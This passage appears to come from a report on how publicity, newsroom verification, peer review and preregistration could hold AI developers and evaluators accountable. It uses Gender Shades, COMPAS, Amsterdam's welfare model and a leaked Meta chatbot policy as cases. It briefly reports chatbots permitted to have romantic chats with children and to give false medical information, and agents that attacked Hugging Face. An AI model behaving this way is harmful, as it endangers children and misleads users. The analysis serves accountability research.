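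Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply. They agreed that the decline in Los Angeles was not significantly different from that in the rest of Southern California, but said it was still pronounced compared with the centre and north of the state. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too.

Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) replied in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that, for grading to explain the fall in illness, a local scheme would have had to protect ten counties almost at once. Inspectors needed months to grade the 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles alone. The outbreak seems to have come mainly from one large egg ranch, and California then tightened its rules for egg producers. Their explanation is more convincing, partly because Jin and Leslie now accept that the corrected analysis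 is more trustworthy.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the other two findings. The grades may still have raised inspection scores and influenced customers without preventing illnesses from eggs that were already contaminated when they reached the kitchen. A published score for AI could fail similarly if a vendor raised its score without treating applicants any better. Ho and colleagues also cite research concluding that public report cards for heart surgery did harm overall because of how hospitals selected patients.

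### The companies an AI audit named

The closest AI equivalent to these studies is *Actionable Auditing* (2019), in which Raji and Buolamwini followed up the Gender Shades audit of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. Gender Shades had named Microsoft, IBM and Face++, made by the Chinese company Megvii, and shown that all three made the most errors on darker-skinned women. In August 2018, about six months after Gender Shades was published, Raji and Buolamwini tested the three again on the same photographs and added Amazon and Kairos.

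| Company | Named in Gender Shades | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | The same, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions with far fewer errors. The other two, Amazon and Kairos, had error rates like those of the named companies before the publicity. The pattern fits specific deterrence but is discouraging for general deterrence, because Amazon and Kairos sold similar products and could read the same news, yet still had a serious problem six months later.

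This was not a controlled test, however. Nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they might have improved a great deal or not at all. Gender Shades did not pick the companies it named at random, and five companies are too few to even out other differences, such as when each had planned its next release. Reusing the same photographs made the two years comparable, but it also meant the named companies knew what kind of test to prepare for.

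No controlled study of how AI companies respond to published audits seems to have appeared since. The 1,060 incidents that Xiao and colleagues analysed in 2025 show what followed exposure, but not what would have happened without it. A publisher with more findings than it could publicise at once could run a better test by drawing lots to decide which to promote first, then retesting every product before promoting the rest. Dangerous faults would have to be left out of the draw. A publisher with a small staff would have to delay some of the other findings anyway.

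### When publicity works

The findings of these studies conflict less than they seem to, because the publicity reached different people, some of whom were much more able to act on it than others.

The people who hear of a finding need some way to penalize the company for ignoring it. Workers in places with strong unions had one, and Brazilian prosecutors had a more direct one. This condition has the best support, because Johnson could compare places with and without it. But having such a way is not enough by itself. The voters in the six trials could have helped remove a politician, but most did not even change their opinion.

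A publisher of AI audit findings should therefore work out who can act on them before deciding where to publish. Job applicants have little leverage over the vendor of a biased hiring tool, but the employers who buy it could cancel their contracts, and a lawyer or regulator could use the audit's figures in a discrimination case. A letter to the vendor's 50 largest customers might therefore achieve more than an article in a national newspaper. At a leading AI developer, engineers who are hard to replace might be in a similar position to Johnson's workers if they were willing to press the company together.

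Coverage in a small outlet can change behaviour if the right people read it. In Johnson's data, OSHA's releases had larger effects where the main newspaper had a smaller circulation, apparently because small papers were more likely to run the story. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) warns that the decline of unions and local news could weaken OSHA's policy. For AI findings, the closest equivalent to a local paper may be the trade press.

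Naming the company matters too, although none of these studies compared named with anonymous reports. Customers need to know which supplier to leave. According to Duke, a former OSHA director said company lawyers had told him that their clients worried more about appearing in a press release than about a fine. For a report to influence competitors, they also have to see that it applies to them. In Johnson's draft, the releases had no effect on workplaces in other sectors, even nearby ones. A report on one vendor's hiring tool might worry other vendors of hiring tools, but it would probably matter little to a company that sells medical chatbots.

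Readers also need a comparison to tell whether a result is bad. A personnel manager may not know what to make of an impact ratio of 0.6 until she learns that rival tools score 0.9. Brazilian voters seem to have compared each audit with what they already expected, which is why a clean report helped a mayor. The evidence for this condition is mixed, though. The messages in the six trials also included comparisons but had no effect, and the ratios published under New York's Local Law 144 were of little use to job seekers.

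One exposure may not have a lasting effect. Avis and colleagues cite a study of Puerto Rico, where audit reports released just before an election reduced corruption, but the improvement disappeared in later rounds. They point out that Brazilian mayors, unlike those in Puerto Rico, could not predict when auditors would come. OSHA also kept issuing releases. A publisher of AI findings could copy this by retesting products at irregular intervals and including competitors that had not yet been in the news, because a vendor that expects a single audit can prepare for it and then stop worrying.

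In the studies of OSHA, Brazil and local newspapers, a government had the power to punish violations. OSHA could inspect and fine the neighbours of the employers it publicised, and Brazil's auditors sent their reports to prosecutors. The local newspapers were private, but Heese and colleagues measured their influence through violations that federal agencies punished. Gender Shades came from researchers with no official powers. The companies it named improved, but it gave no clear sign that other companies were deterred. The evidence therefore does not show that a private publisher could deter companies that no regulator was watching. Deterrence is more likely for hiring tools, where discrimination law already lets applicants and regulators act on a finding, than for faults in AI that no law yet covers.

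## How investigative newsrooms check and publish technical findings

Publicity can harm a company that has done nothing wrong, so a newsroom has to check a finding before naming anyone. Investigative reporters have developed a procedure for this in which each step guards against a different kind of mistake. ProPublica's 2016 investigation of a criminal risk score is a well-documented example of applying the procedure to an algorithm, though an outsider later found an error that everyone involved had missed.

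### From a tip to a draft

Many investigations begin with a tip or a complaint. In the UNESCO manual *Story-Based Inquiry*, Hunter (2026) tells reporters to turn that lead into a hypothesis, a provisional version of the story that they then try to verify. The complaint "the hiring tool is unfair" is too vague to test. If the hypothesis is that the tool rejects qualified minority applicants for sales jobs more often than other applicants, a reporter knows what data to collect and what result would disprove it.

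Reporters may then look only for facts that fit. At Mission Investigate, a Swedish public television programme, a colleague argues against the story from the first planning meeting to the final check. Nils Hanson, its executive producer for 14 years, describes the system in a guide for GIJN, the Global Investigative Journalism Network. The first meeting is meant to catch weak ideas before the newsroom invests in them. A second meeting, held once there is a draft, is meant to catch confirmation bias and explanations the reporter has overlooked. One of the questions is whether the public would be disappointed to learn what the story leaves out.

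Between the meetings, reporters gather evidence. Hanson wants original documents wherever they exist, because other outlets may have made mistakes. Public bodies often have to answer records requests, and journalists at a 2025 GIJN meeting recommended asking for contracts, impact assessments and user manuals first, and for code and data later. Private companies can usually refuse such requests, but reporters can still study a company's product by collecting its output or asking users to share their data.

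The analysis can be wrong even when the data are sound. For complex data, Hanson suggests asking an outside expert, who may do it for free, to check the figures or the method. An expert is the person most likely to catch a mistake like pooling two jobs in the invented hiring case. The arithmetic in that case was correct, so a fact-checker who compared the story with the spreadsheet would have approved the story.

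### The letter, the fact-check and the lawyer

Before publication, the newsroom sends the subject a "no surprises" letter that lists the story's main claims and requests a response by a deadline. Newsrooms do this to catch factual errors and missing context, since the subject usually knows the case better than the reporter. In GIJN's *Seeking Comment for Your Investigation*, Will Fitzgibbon of the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) says the notice period can range from a day to a month.

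Newsrooms give the subject of a story a chance to reply but no editorial control. Hunter advises letting people correct their own quotations for accuracy, but not letting them remove an admission. They should see the whole story only in the rare cases where it centres on them and is so technical that the reporter could easily get it wrong. Stories about some AI findings might meet both conditions.

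The letter also has risks. The subject may delete web pages, attack the reporters before publication or send many irrelevant documents to cause delay. An AI vendor could change its model without announcing it, so a reporter should save the outputs and record the version before sending the letter.

Someone other than the reporter then fact-checks the story line by line, tracing every verifiable statement to a source. In Journalismfund.eu's *Fact-checking*, Hanson blames many published errors on reporters who check their own work. Hunter quotes Ariel Hart, a fact-checker at the Columbia Journalism Review, who wrote, "I have never checked a story that had no mistakes". Fact-checking catches wrong names, dates and figures, as well as wording that goes beyond the evidence. For instance, a reporter must prove intent to write that an employer "ignored" safety rules, but not to write that it "did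 not follow" them.

A lawyer then looks for claims that the newsroom believes but could not defend in court. According to Hunter, courts in most countries ask whether the reporter had enough proof, whether the reporter hid or neglected contrary evidence, and whether the story served a public interest. The Vance Center's *Crisis Ready Journalism* (2024) advises reporters to keep thorough records and separate opinion from fact. Legal review protects people from unfounded accusations, but it may lead an editor to cut a true claim that would be expensive to defend.

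Publishing the methods and data lets outsiders find errors that all these people missed, which the newsroom can then correct. Follow-up reporting helps keep coverage from ending when the subject denies everything. When Anne-Marie Casteret exposed France's contaminated blood scandal in 1991, she had nine more articles ready to rebut the denials she expected, and she used them all. Hunter complains that many reporters still just publish and wait for a reaction.

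### Sharing the work and the risk

Some investigations are too large for one newsroom. In 2016 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) and its partners published the Panama Papers, which used a law firm's leaked files to investigate offshore companies. A research review by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) notes that the work took more than a year and involved millions of documents, which the team had to make searchable by computer.

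A consortium can check more because its members know different things. A reporter in the right country can compare a name in a leaked file with local company and court records, and may realise that it belongs to a different person. Partners also help each other get replies. Fitzgibbon once reached a politician in Togo who had ignored Togolese reporters for weeks. The politician answered because they saw a Washington dialling code and assumed the embassy was calling. For the Panama Papers, Fitzgibbon's team sent letters setting out its findings four weeks before publication.

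Partners can share legal risk by publishing the same story in several countries. If a court stops one outlet, the others can still publish, and suing all of them costs the subject more. Clothilde Redfern, who runs Reporters Shield, an organisation that defends journalists against abusive lawsuits, recommends this in Hunter's manual, but warns that a cross-border story may have to satisfy several countries' laws on defamation, data protection and official secrets.

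However, if twenty newsrooms all rely on one team's analysis of a dataset, they have not checked it independently and will all publish its mistakes. A consortium investigating a hiring tool would do better to have two partners analyse the data separately before they compare results.

### ProPublica and the COMPAS score

ProPublica investigated COMPAS, software made by Northpointe that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County, Florida, uses it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. The reporters chose Broward partly because Florida has strong open-records laws, and they obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed there in 2013 and 2014 through a records request.

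In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica reports that it kept only the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. In a check of 400 random cases, 3.75 per cent of the matches were wrong. ProPublica counted people as reoffending if they were booked into jail for a new offence within two years, a period it took from Northpointe's guide. It also followed the guide in treating medium and high scores together as "higher risk".

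Northpointe disputed the analysis before publication. According to ProPublica's main article, *Machine Bias*, the company also disclosed the basics of its formula, such as its use of education and employment, but not the exact calculations. It shared this information on Sunday 22 May, the day before the story ran, so the reporters had very little time to use it.

| Broward County | Black defendants | White defendants |
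|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51.4%) | 966 of 2,454 (39.4%) |
| Did not reoffend, but had a higher-risk label | 805 of 1,795 (44.8%) | 349 of 1,488 (23.5%) |
| Reoffended, but had a low-risk label | 532 of 1,901 (28.0%) | 461 of 966 (47.7%) |
| Higher-risk labels that proved right | 1,369 of 2,174 (63.0%) | 505 of 854 (59.1%) |

ProPublica focused on the second and third rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been labelled higher risk, and white reoffenders were more likely than black reoffenders to have been labelled low risk. ProPublica called the software "biased against blacks" in the article's subheading.

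Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally" rejected that conclusion. The company relied on the last row, arguing that a higher-risk label was about equally likely to be correct for either group. It said the other differences were to be expected when an unbiased score is applied to groups with different distributions of risk.

### How both sides could be right

Northpointe's claim and ProPublica's figures are compatible, and a short derivation shows why. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people labelled higher-risk who reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders who are not labelled higher-risk, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders who are.

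1. In a group of N people, N × p reoffend. The score catches a share 1 − FNR of them, so there are N × p × (1 − FNR) correct labels.
2. For every correct label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. At a PPV of 60 per cent, for instance, that is 40 wrong labels for every 60 correct ones.
3. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong labels.
4. Dividing that by the N × (1 − p) people who did not reoffend gives the false positive rate, and N cancels out:

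FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The Broward figures give:

- Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448
- White defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235

The first factor depends only on the reoffending rate, and it is 1.63 times as large for Black defendants. Even with the same PPV and FNR for both groups, Black defendants who did not reoffend would have been 1.63 times as likely to get a wrong label. The actual ratio was 1.91, mainly because the score also correctly flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders. An unbiased score can produce this difference too, since a group with higher scores overall has a larger share of its members above any fixed cut-off.

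Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this formula to show that when groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score with equal PPVs cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates. If Northpointe had kept the PPV for Black defendants at 63 per cent and cut their false positive rate to the white level, the score could have flagged only about 38 per cent of Black reoffenders, instead of 72 per cent.

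The formula does not show which measure of fairness matters more. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a score might be unbiased from the judge's point of view and still be biased from the defendant's. A judge wants to know how often a higher-risk label is right, while a defendant who will not reoffend cares about the chance of getting one by mistake. Chouldechova showed that if the label leads to harsher treatment, unequal error rates can mean heavier penalties for Black defendants. The data also count arrests rather than crimes, so heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods could account for some of the difference in p, the recorded reoffending rate.

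ProPublica was therefore right about the error rates, but when it called the software biased, it presented one side of an argument about fairness as a finding. Northpointe's defence was also incomplete, because the extra wrong labels can still do harm even if the labels are equally reliable for both groups.

### The mistake that everyone missed

Northpointe followed up with a 37-page critique, which ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered point by point. The response conceded one small error, overlapping time periods for four of 10,985 defendants in one analysis, but neither side noticed a much larger problem.

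Matias Barenstein, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission working independently of the agency, found the problem three years later. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) explains that the reporters had collected criminal records up to 1 April 2016, so they could not follow anyone scored after 1 April 2014 for a full two years. The reporters dropped the people in this group who had no new arrest but kept those who did, which left 998 reoffenders who should not have been in the two-year data. Barenstein noticed it by plotting defendants by score date, which showed that everyone left in the data after the cut-off was a reoffender.

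When he removed them, the overall rate of reoffending fell from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent. The corrected reoffending rates were 43 per cent for Black defendants and 30 per cent for white defendants. The false positive rates did not change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rates barely moved, so ProPublica's main finding held. The correction weakened Northpointe's argument more, since the share of higher-risk labels that proved right fell to 55 per cent for Black defendants and 49 per cent for white defendants.

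The usual checks were not well suited to catching this error. A fact-checker can trace a percentage to a table without asking how someone built it. The company had the expertise and a strong motive to find fault, yet it used the flawed data in its own reply. Barenstein could find the mistake only because ProPublica had published its data.

Publishing the dataset also spread the mistake, because the dataset became one of the most widely used in research on algorithmic fairness and Barenstein found that researchers had generally used it as it was. But publication also let researchers ask questions that ProPublica had not pursued. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019), for example, used the data to test how well COMPAS worked for Hispanic defendants. An institution that publishes datasets could reduce the risk of spreading errors by paying someone to rebuild each dataset from the raw records before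 release.

### Testing Amsterdam's welfare model

In 2025 the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated Smart Check, an algorithm Amsterdam had built to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. The city had tried hard to make it fair. The algorithm used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city had trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

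Lighthouse asked Amsterdam for the records in January 2023, and the city complied at once. It had taken the newsroom two years to get the training data, model and code for a similar system elsewhere, as it recounts in *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*. But European privacy law stopped Amsterdam from sharing data on individual applicants, so the reporters wrote the tests and sent them to the city, which ran them on the real data and returned only totals.

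Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the first version of the model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Flagged people who did not need investigating | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| People who did not need investigating but were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |

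As in the COMPAS dispute, the result depends on the measure. The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the measure in the second row, but much harder on non-Dutch applicants by the one in the third. Amsterdam chose the measure in the last row as its standard because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

The city then adjusted the weight of different cases in the training data, and most of the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants disappeared. But in a live trial from June to August 2023, the bias reversed. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch applicants, and women 22 per cent more often than men. The city abandoned the model, which had also led to more investigations without being much better than caseworkers at finding real problems.

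Remote testing gave the reporters far more information than the city's summary would have, but they had to trust the city to run the tests honestly. Lighthouse acknowledges that officials could in principle have invented the numbers, although the results largely matched internal reports it had seen. The city also failed to reproduce some of its earlier results exactly. A publishing institution could use remote testing with a hiring vendor that cannot release applicants' records, preferably with an outsider watching the tests.

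Even careful publishers can leave discrepancies unexplained. Lighthouse says in its methodology that Amsterdam announced the end of the trial in November 2023, but in its project summary, *The Limits of Ethical AI*, it says the city shelved the project in autumn 2024. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register, under *Researchworthiness*, lists September 2023 as the end date. These dates may mark different stages of one decision, but a reader cannot tell.

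### Meta's chatbot rules

Some findings need no statistics. On 14 August 2025, Reuters' *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (2025) revealed an internal document of about 200 pages in which Meta told its staff what its chatbots could say. The rules allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", give false medical information and help users argue that Black people were less intelligent than white people.

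Reuters mainly needed to verify that the document was real, and only Meta could confirm that with certainty. Meta did so when Reuters asked, according to Computing's *Meta's AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors*. Meta also said that it had removed the passages on romantic conversations with children after receiving Reuters' questions. The company said the passages were inconsistent with its broader policies, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*.

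Senator Edward Markey, who had written to Meta about its chatbots in 2023, wrote again in *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*, accusing the company of not changing its rules until Reuters made them public. Meta said it had already changed them in response to the reporter's questions. Later that month the company further restricted its chatbots from discussing self-harm or romance with teenagers, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens about self-harm* (2025).

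The leaked document showed that Meta had approved of its chatbots flirting with children. If an outside tester had found a chatbot doing this with a child's account, Meta could have called it a malfunction. But the document could not show how often the chatbots did it, which would have taken systematic testing. A publisher that combined leaked documents with tests could show both what a company had approved and how often it happened.

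### What newsrooms are likely to get wrong

Newsrooms' preference for dramatic cases may have helped journalism come first in the survey of audits' impact, but readers who know AI only from such stories could easily think that most systems are as bad as the ones in the news. Lighthouse says that earlier reporting on welfare algorithms, including its own, covered the worst examples and so avoided harder questions about what a fair system would look like. Prizes may encourage newsrooms to choose such examples because, as Hunter points out, judges look partly for results, which have to appear within a year at most.

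Simplification can also reverse a finding. In its plain-language answer to Northpointe, ProPublica wrote that 45 per cent of Black "higher risk" defendants had been misclassified, compared with 23 per cent of white ones. Those figures are the percentages of Black and white defendants who were labelled higher risk among those who did not reoffend. Among defendants labelled higher risk, 37 per cent of Black people and 41 per cent of white people did not reoffend, so the misclassification rate ProPublica described was higher for white defendants. ProPublica had confused the measures that it and Northpointe were arguing about. Looking up the numbers would not have exposed the mistake, because both 45 and 23 appear in ProPublica's tables.

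Avoiding such mistakes takes technical skill, which many newsrooms lack. CNTI's review describes interviews at 25 Dutch news organisations, where investigative reporters and IT specialists had trouble understanding each other. Reporters could not always explain what they needed, and the specialists assumed knowledge that reporters did not have. The interviews were about using AI tools, so they are only indirect evidence about reading AI evaluations, though reading evaluations is probably no easier.

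Training has begun to improve. The *AI Accountability Reporting Guide*, from GIJN and the Pulitzer Center, a non-profit that supports journalism, divides the subject into data, computing power, models and applications. It also gives examples of reporting based on a system's output. One outlet analysed 3,000 pictures from the image generator Midjourney and found crude national stereotypes. Reporters in the Philippines collected thousands of fare quotes from the ride-hailing company Grab and concluded that it always added a surge fee.

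None of the guide's examples concerns a test of what the most capable models can do. A reporter judging such a test would need to know how many attempts the model had, whether its safeguards were on and how closely the tasks resembled real work. In its review, CNTI recommends relying on people who understand both journalism and technology, and says existing staff can take on the role. A small newsroom may have nobody suitable. A publishing institution could employ a few such people and lend them out, although it would have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

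## What peer review and study registration catch and miss

Journals and conferences have the technical reviewers that many newsrooms lack, because researchers referee one another's papers, usually without pay. An editor sends a paper to a few specialists, who look for faults and recommend accepting or rejecting it. In experiments, though, referees missed most of the errors that editors had planted in test papers. Referees also never see the studies that researchers don't submit, which is one reason medical researchers are asked to register trials before they begin.

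### What a journal does besides refereeing

A journal gives a paper a date, a fixed text and a permanent place, and gives critics somewhere to send corrections. If the errors are serious, the editor can retract the paper, which normally leaves it available but marks it as unreliable. *The Peer Review Process*, a survey of research on refereeing, treats retraction as essential to maintaining standards but fallible.

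Most AI evaluations appear in companies' system cards, evaluators' reports and preprints, without these services. A company can replace a system card on its website without saying what it changed. The preprint server arXiv keeps every dated version of a paper but doesn't make authors answer critics. A publishing institution could provide a permanent record and a corrections page fairly cheaply, whether or not it used referees.

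### What referees find

In 1998 Fiona Godlee of the BMJ, a British medical journal, and two colleagues added eight errors to a paper the journal was about to publish. They sent the paper to 420 potential referees, and the 221 who replied found an average of two errors. Sixteen per cent found none, and *The Peer Review Process* notes that nobody found more than five.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, tested whether training helps referees find errors. They randomly assigned 607 BMJ referees to a face-to-face course, a self-taught course or no course, and sent each referee three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors. The courses made little difference. Referees found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, before any training, and 2.71 and 3.0 in the next two.

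Even several referees can miss many errors. If three referees each had a 29 per cent chance (2.58 out of nine) of spotting any given error, together they would find about 64 per cent of the errors and miss about three of the nine. In practice they would probably miss more, because referees tend to notice the same, easier errors.

These counts are a little unfair to referees, because an editor needs only one fatal flaw to reject a paper. One referee who took part in the BMJ's eight-error test later wrote to Times Higher Education that he had stopped after listing three fatal flaws and offered a fuller review if the editors wanted one. But when Schroter and colleagues tested referees, fewer than 40 per cent of those who did not recommend rejection spotted even the most noticeable fault, a biased method of assigning patients to treatments.

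Referees are especially poorly placed to catch errors in the data. *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, on mistakes in medical statistics, notes that they seldom have a paper's data or code and would not realistically have time to check them. An ordinary referee would probably have missed the surplus reoffenders in ProPublica's COMPAS data, as the newsroom's own checks did.

### Two committees and the same papers

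NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. The table shows both sets of results, as reported in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023).

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
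| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| The same, if both committees had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

A different set of referees would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. This is still more consistent than chance, since two committees choosing at random would have agreed on only 23.5 per cent of accepted papers, according to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021).

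The committees seem to have disagreed mainly about how good a paper was, and much less about whether it was wrong. In 2021 the organisers accepted any duplicated paper that either committee had recommended, unless it had a fatal flaw, and they rejected only four for that reason. Referees miss many flaws, so more than four may have had a fatal one. The committees disagreed most about which papers deserved special attention. One chose 29 papers for a talk or a "spotlight" and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. A publisher of audit findings could avoid much of this inconsistency by publishing every finding that passes its checks, instead of only the most exciting quarter.

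### Trials that doctors never saw

Medical researchers have measured how many studies go unpublished. To get a drug approved in the United States, a company must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials, including failed ones. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what journals had published.

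| FDA's view of the trial | Published in line with the FDA's view | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94 per cent) apparently positive. The FDA considered only 38 of the 74 trials (51 per cent) positive. The published results also made the drugs look 32 per cent more effective than the full set did. Referees could have read every submitted paper carefully and still not known about trials that nobody had submitted. The study could not establish whether the companies had withheld the missing trials or the journals had rejected them.

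A trial register is a public list on which researchers enter a trial, with its main outcome, before they start. In 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors announced that advance registration would be a condition of publication, and a 2007 American law made it compulsory for many trials. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) then repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had reported seven of the 15 negative trials (47 per cent) in line with the FDA's view, up from 11 per cent for the older drugs by the update's count, which differs slightly from the original study's. The published papers still exaggerated the drugs' effect, but by about a fifth instead of a third.

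This improvement depends on the choices of a few companies. Five of the six unpublished trials were of one drug, vilazodone, and all trials of the two newest drugs were published. The newer trials were also about three times as large, and a large trial may be harder to hide. Turner and colleagues add that lawsuits and critical articles about antidepressants might have improved reporting even without the new rules.

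### Outcomes chosen in advance

Registration should also stop researchers from measuring many outcomes and then presenting the most flattering one as the study's main outcome. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, and 17 of them found a significant benefit on their main outcome. All 25 later trials had been registered, and only two found a significant benefit.

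Twelve of those 25 trials reported a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If neither of the two successes is among these twelve, researchers who were free to choose their outcome afterwards could have claimed success in 14 trials, or 56 per cent, which is almost exactly the earlier rate of 57 per cent.

Even so, Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the fall. Registration began for the whole group at the same point, so anything else that changed around 2000 might also explain the fall. For example, ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for new treatments to help, and the institute had become more closely involved in designing and running its trials.

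### How to register an AI evaluation

An AI evaluator has even more freedom than a medical researcher. It can reword a prompt, change a setting and run the test again within minutes, then report only the version that gave the answer it wanted. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes a template for fixing these choices beforehand. Combined with a registry that follows up, the procedure might look like this:

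1. The evaluator names the exact version of the model and the settings, including how much text the model may produce and how many retries it gets.
2. It writes down the prompts, the number of attempts, the scoring method and the result that would count as a failure.
3. It deposits this plan with an outside registry, which dates it. If a developer could train its model on the questions, the registry publishes only a hash of them, as Anthropic does with undisclosed software flaws.
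4. The evaluator runs the test and reports every planned result. It lists separately any changes to the plan and anything it found by surprise.
5. If no report appears by an agreed date, the registry marks the entry as overdue.

Some researchers already do much of this. For *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the team locked its predictions, prompts, pass marks and scoring scripts in a file before testing Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its software also stopped if a company's server responded with a different version of the model. The team kept the file in its own code repository, where any tampering should be visible. An outside registry would provide stronger proof, because a repository's owner can rewrite its history.

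In the invented hiring case, the university team could have registered a plan to analyse the sales and accounts jobs separately. The vendor could still have published the pooled ratio of 0.975, but it could not have accused the team of splitting the jobs after seeing the figures.

A dishonest evaluator could still test a public model in private and then register a plan it knew would work. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest registering a plan for a model that does not exist yet. They used language models as judges in two tasks where there was nothing to find. In one, the models looked for AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. Nearly three-quarters of the time, a combination that produced a false effect on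 one model did not produce one on the next model released. They had registered this experiment in March 2026, and on the first new model that qualified, six of the seven combinations that had produced false effects no longer did.

Their method suits research that uses a model as a measuring instrument. An audit is about one model, so if a fault is absent from the next release, either the finding was false or the company has fixed the fault. Auditors of unreleased models would do better to register before the developer gives them access, because the developer can confirm when access began. Registration also does little for unplanned discoveries. No evaluator would have registered a prediction that OpenAI's agents would attack Hugging Face, and such a finding deserves publication with a note that it was unexpected.

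### Who could enforce it

Turner and colleagues report that trial registrations rose by 73 per cent within five months in 2005, after medical journal editors announced that they would make registration a condition of publication. The 2007 law has been less effective, with more than $5 billion in fines uncollected by the time Turner and colleagues published their update. Many journals that support the editors' policy still publish trials that were registered late or not at all.

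AI companies do not need to publish in journals, so editors have little power over them. A conference could require registration for the papers it accepts, but this would not affect system cards. The FDA sees every trial because it can refuse to approve a drug, whereas under the US state laws on frontier AI, developers must submit reports but do not have to wait for approval. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits before buying AI, and governments could add registration to that requirement. Independent evaluators could also register their own tests of a developer's model, if their contracts allow it.

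Without such a requirement, a publishing institution could run a voluntary registry and make registration a condition for publishing routine evaluations. The most useful part would be the list of overdue results, since readers otherwise can't tell that a result is missing. But as with a voluntary registry of audit results, companies could leave out tests they expected to fail, so registration would mainly help evaluators who were already honest prove it.

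Nobody can yet say how many AI results go unpublished, because no regulator holds a full list of the tests that companies run. There are only hints, such as an anonymous former OpenAI researcher's statement in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. This is one source at one company, but the bias described is the same kind that Turner found in antidepressant trials.

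### How often anyone repeats an AI result

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks (standard tests). For 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5 per cent about half the time.

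Two organisations may have used different prompts or settings, so such differences do not mean that half of the results were wrong. Readers can seldom check whether this was the reason, because 96.5 per cent of the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the developers' reports supplied none of these details and the outsiders' reports supplied 16.6 per cent of them. These figures come from databases, so some of the missing details may be in documents that the databases did not capture.

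Reuel and colleagues did not count corrections, and counting them for system cards would be hard while companies can edit the cards without notice.

### Reviewing work that is already public

The Unjournal, a grant-funded organisation, publishes experts' evaluations of research that is already online. It has produced more than 55 sets of evaluations, according to *Just Ask the Model*. This kind of review does not delay publication, and readers can see the criticism and the rating next to the work. However, the review can come after people have already relied on the research.

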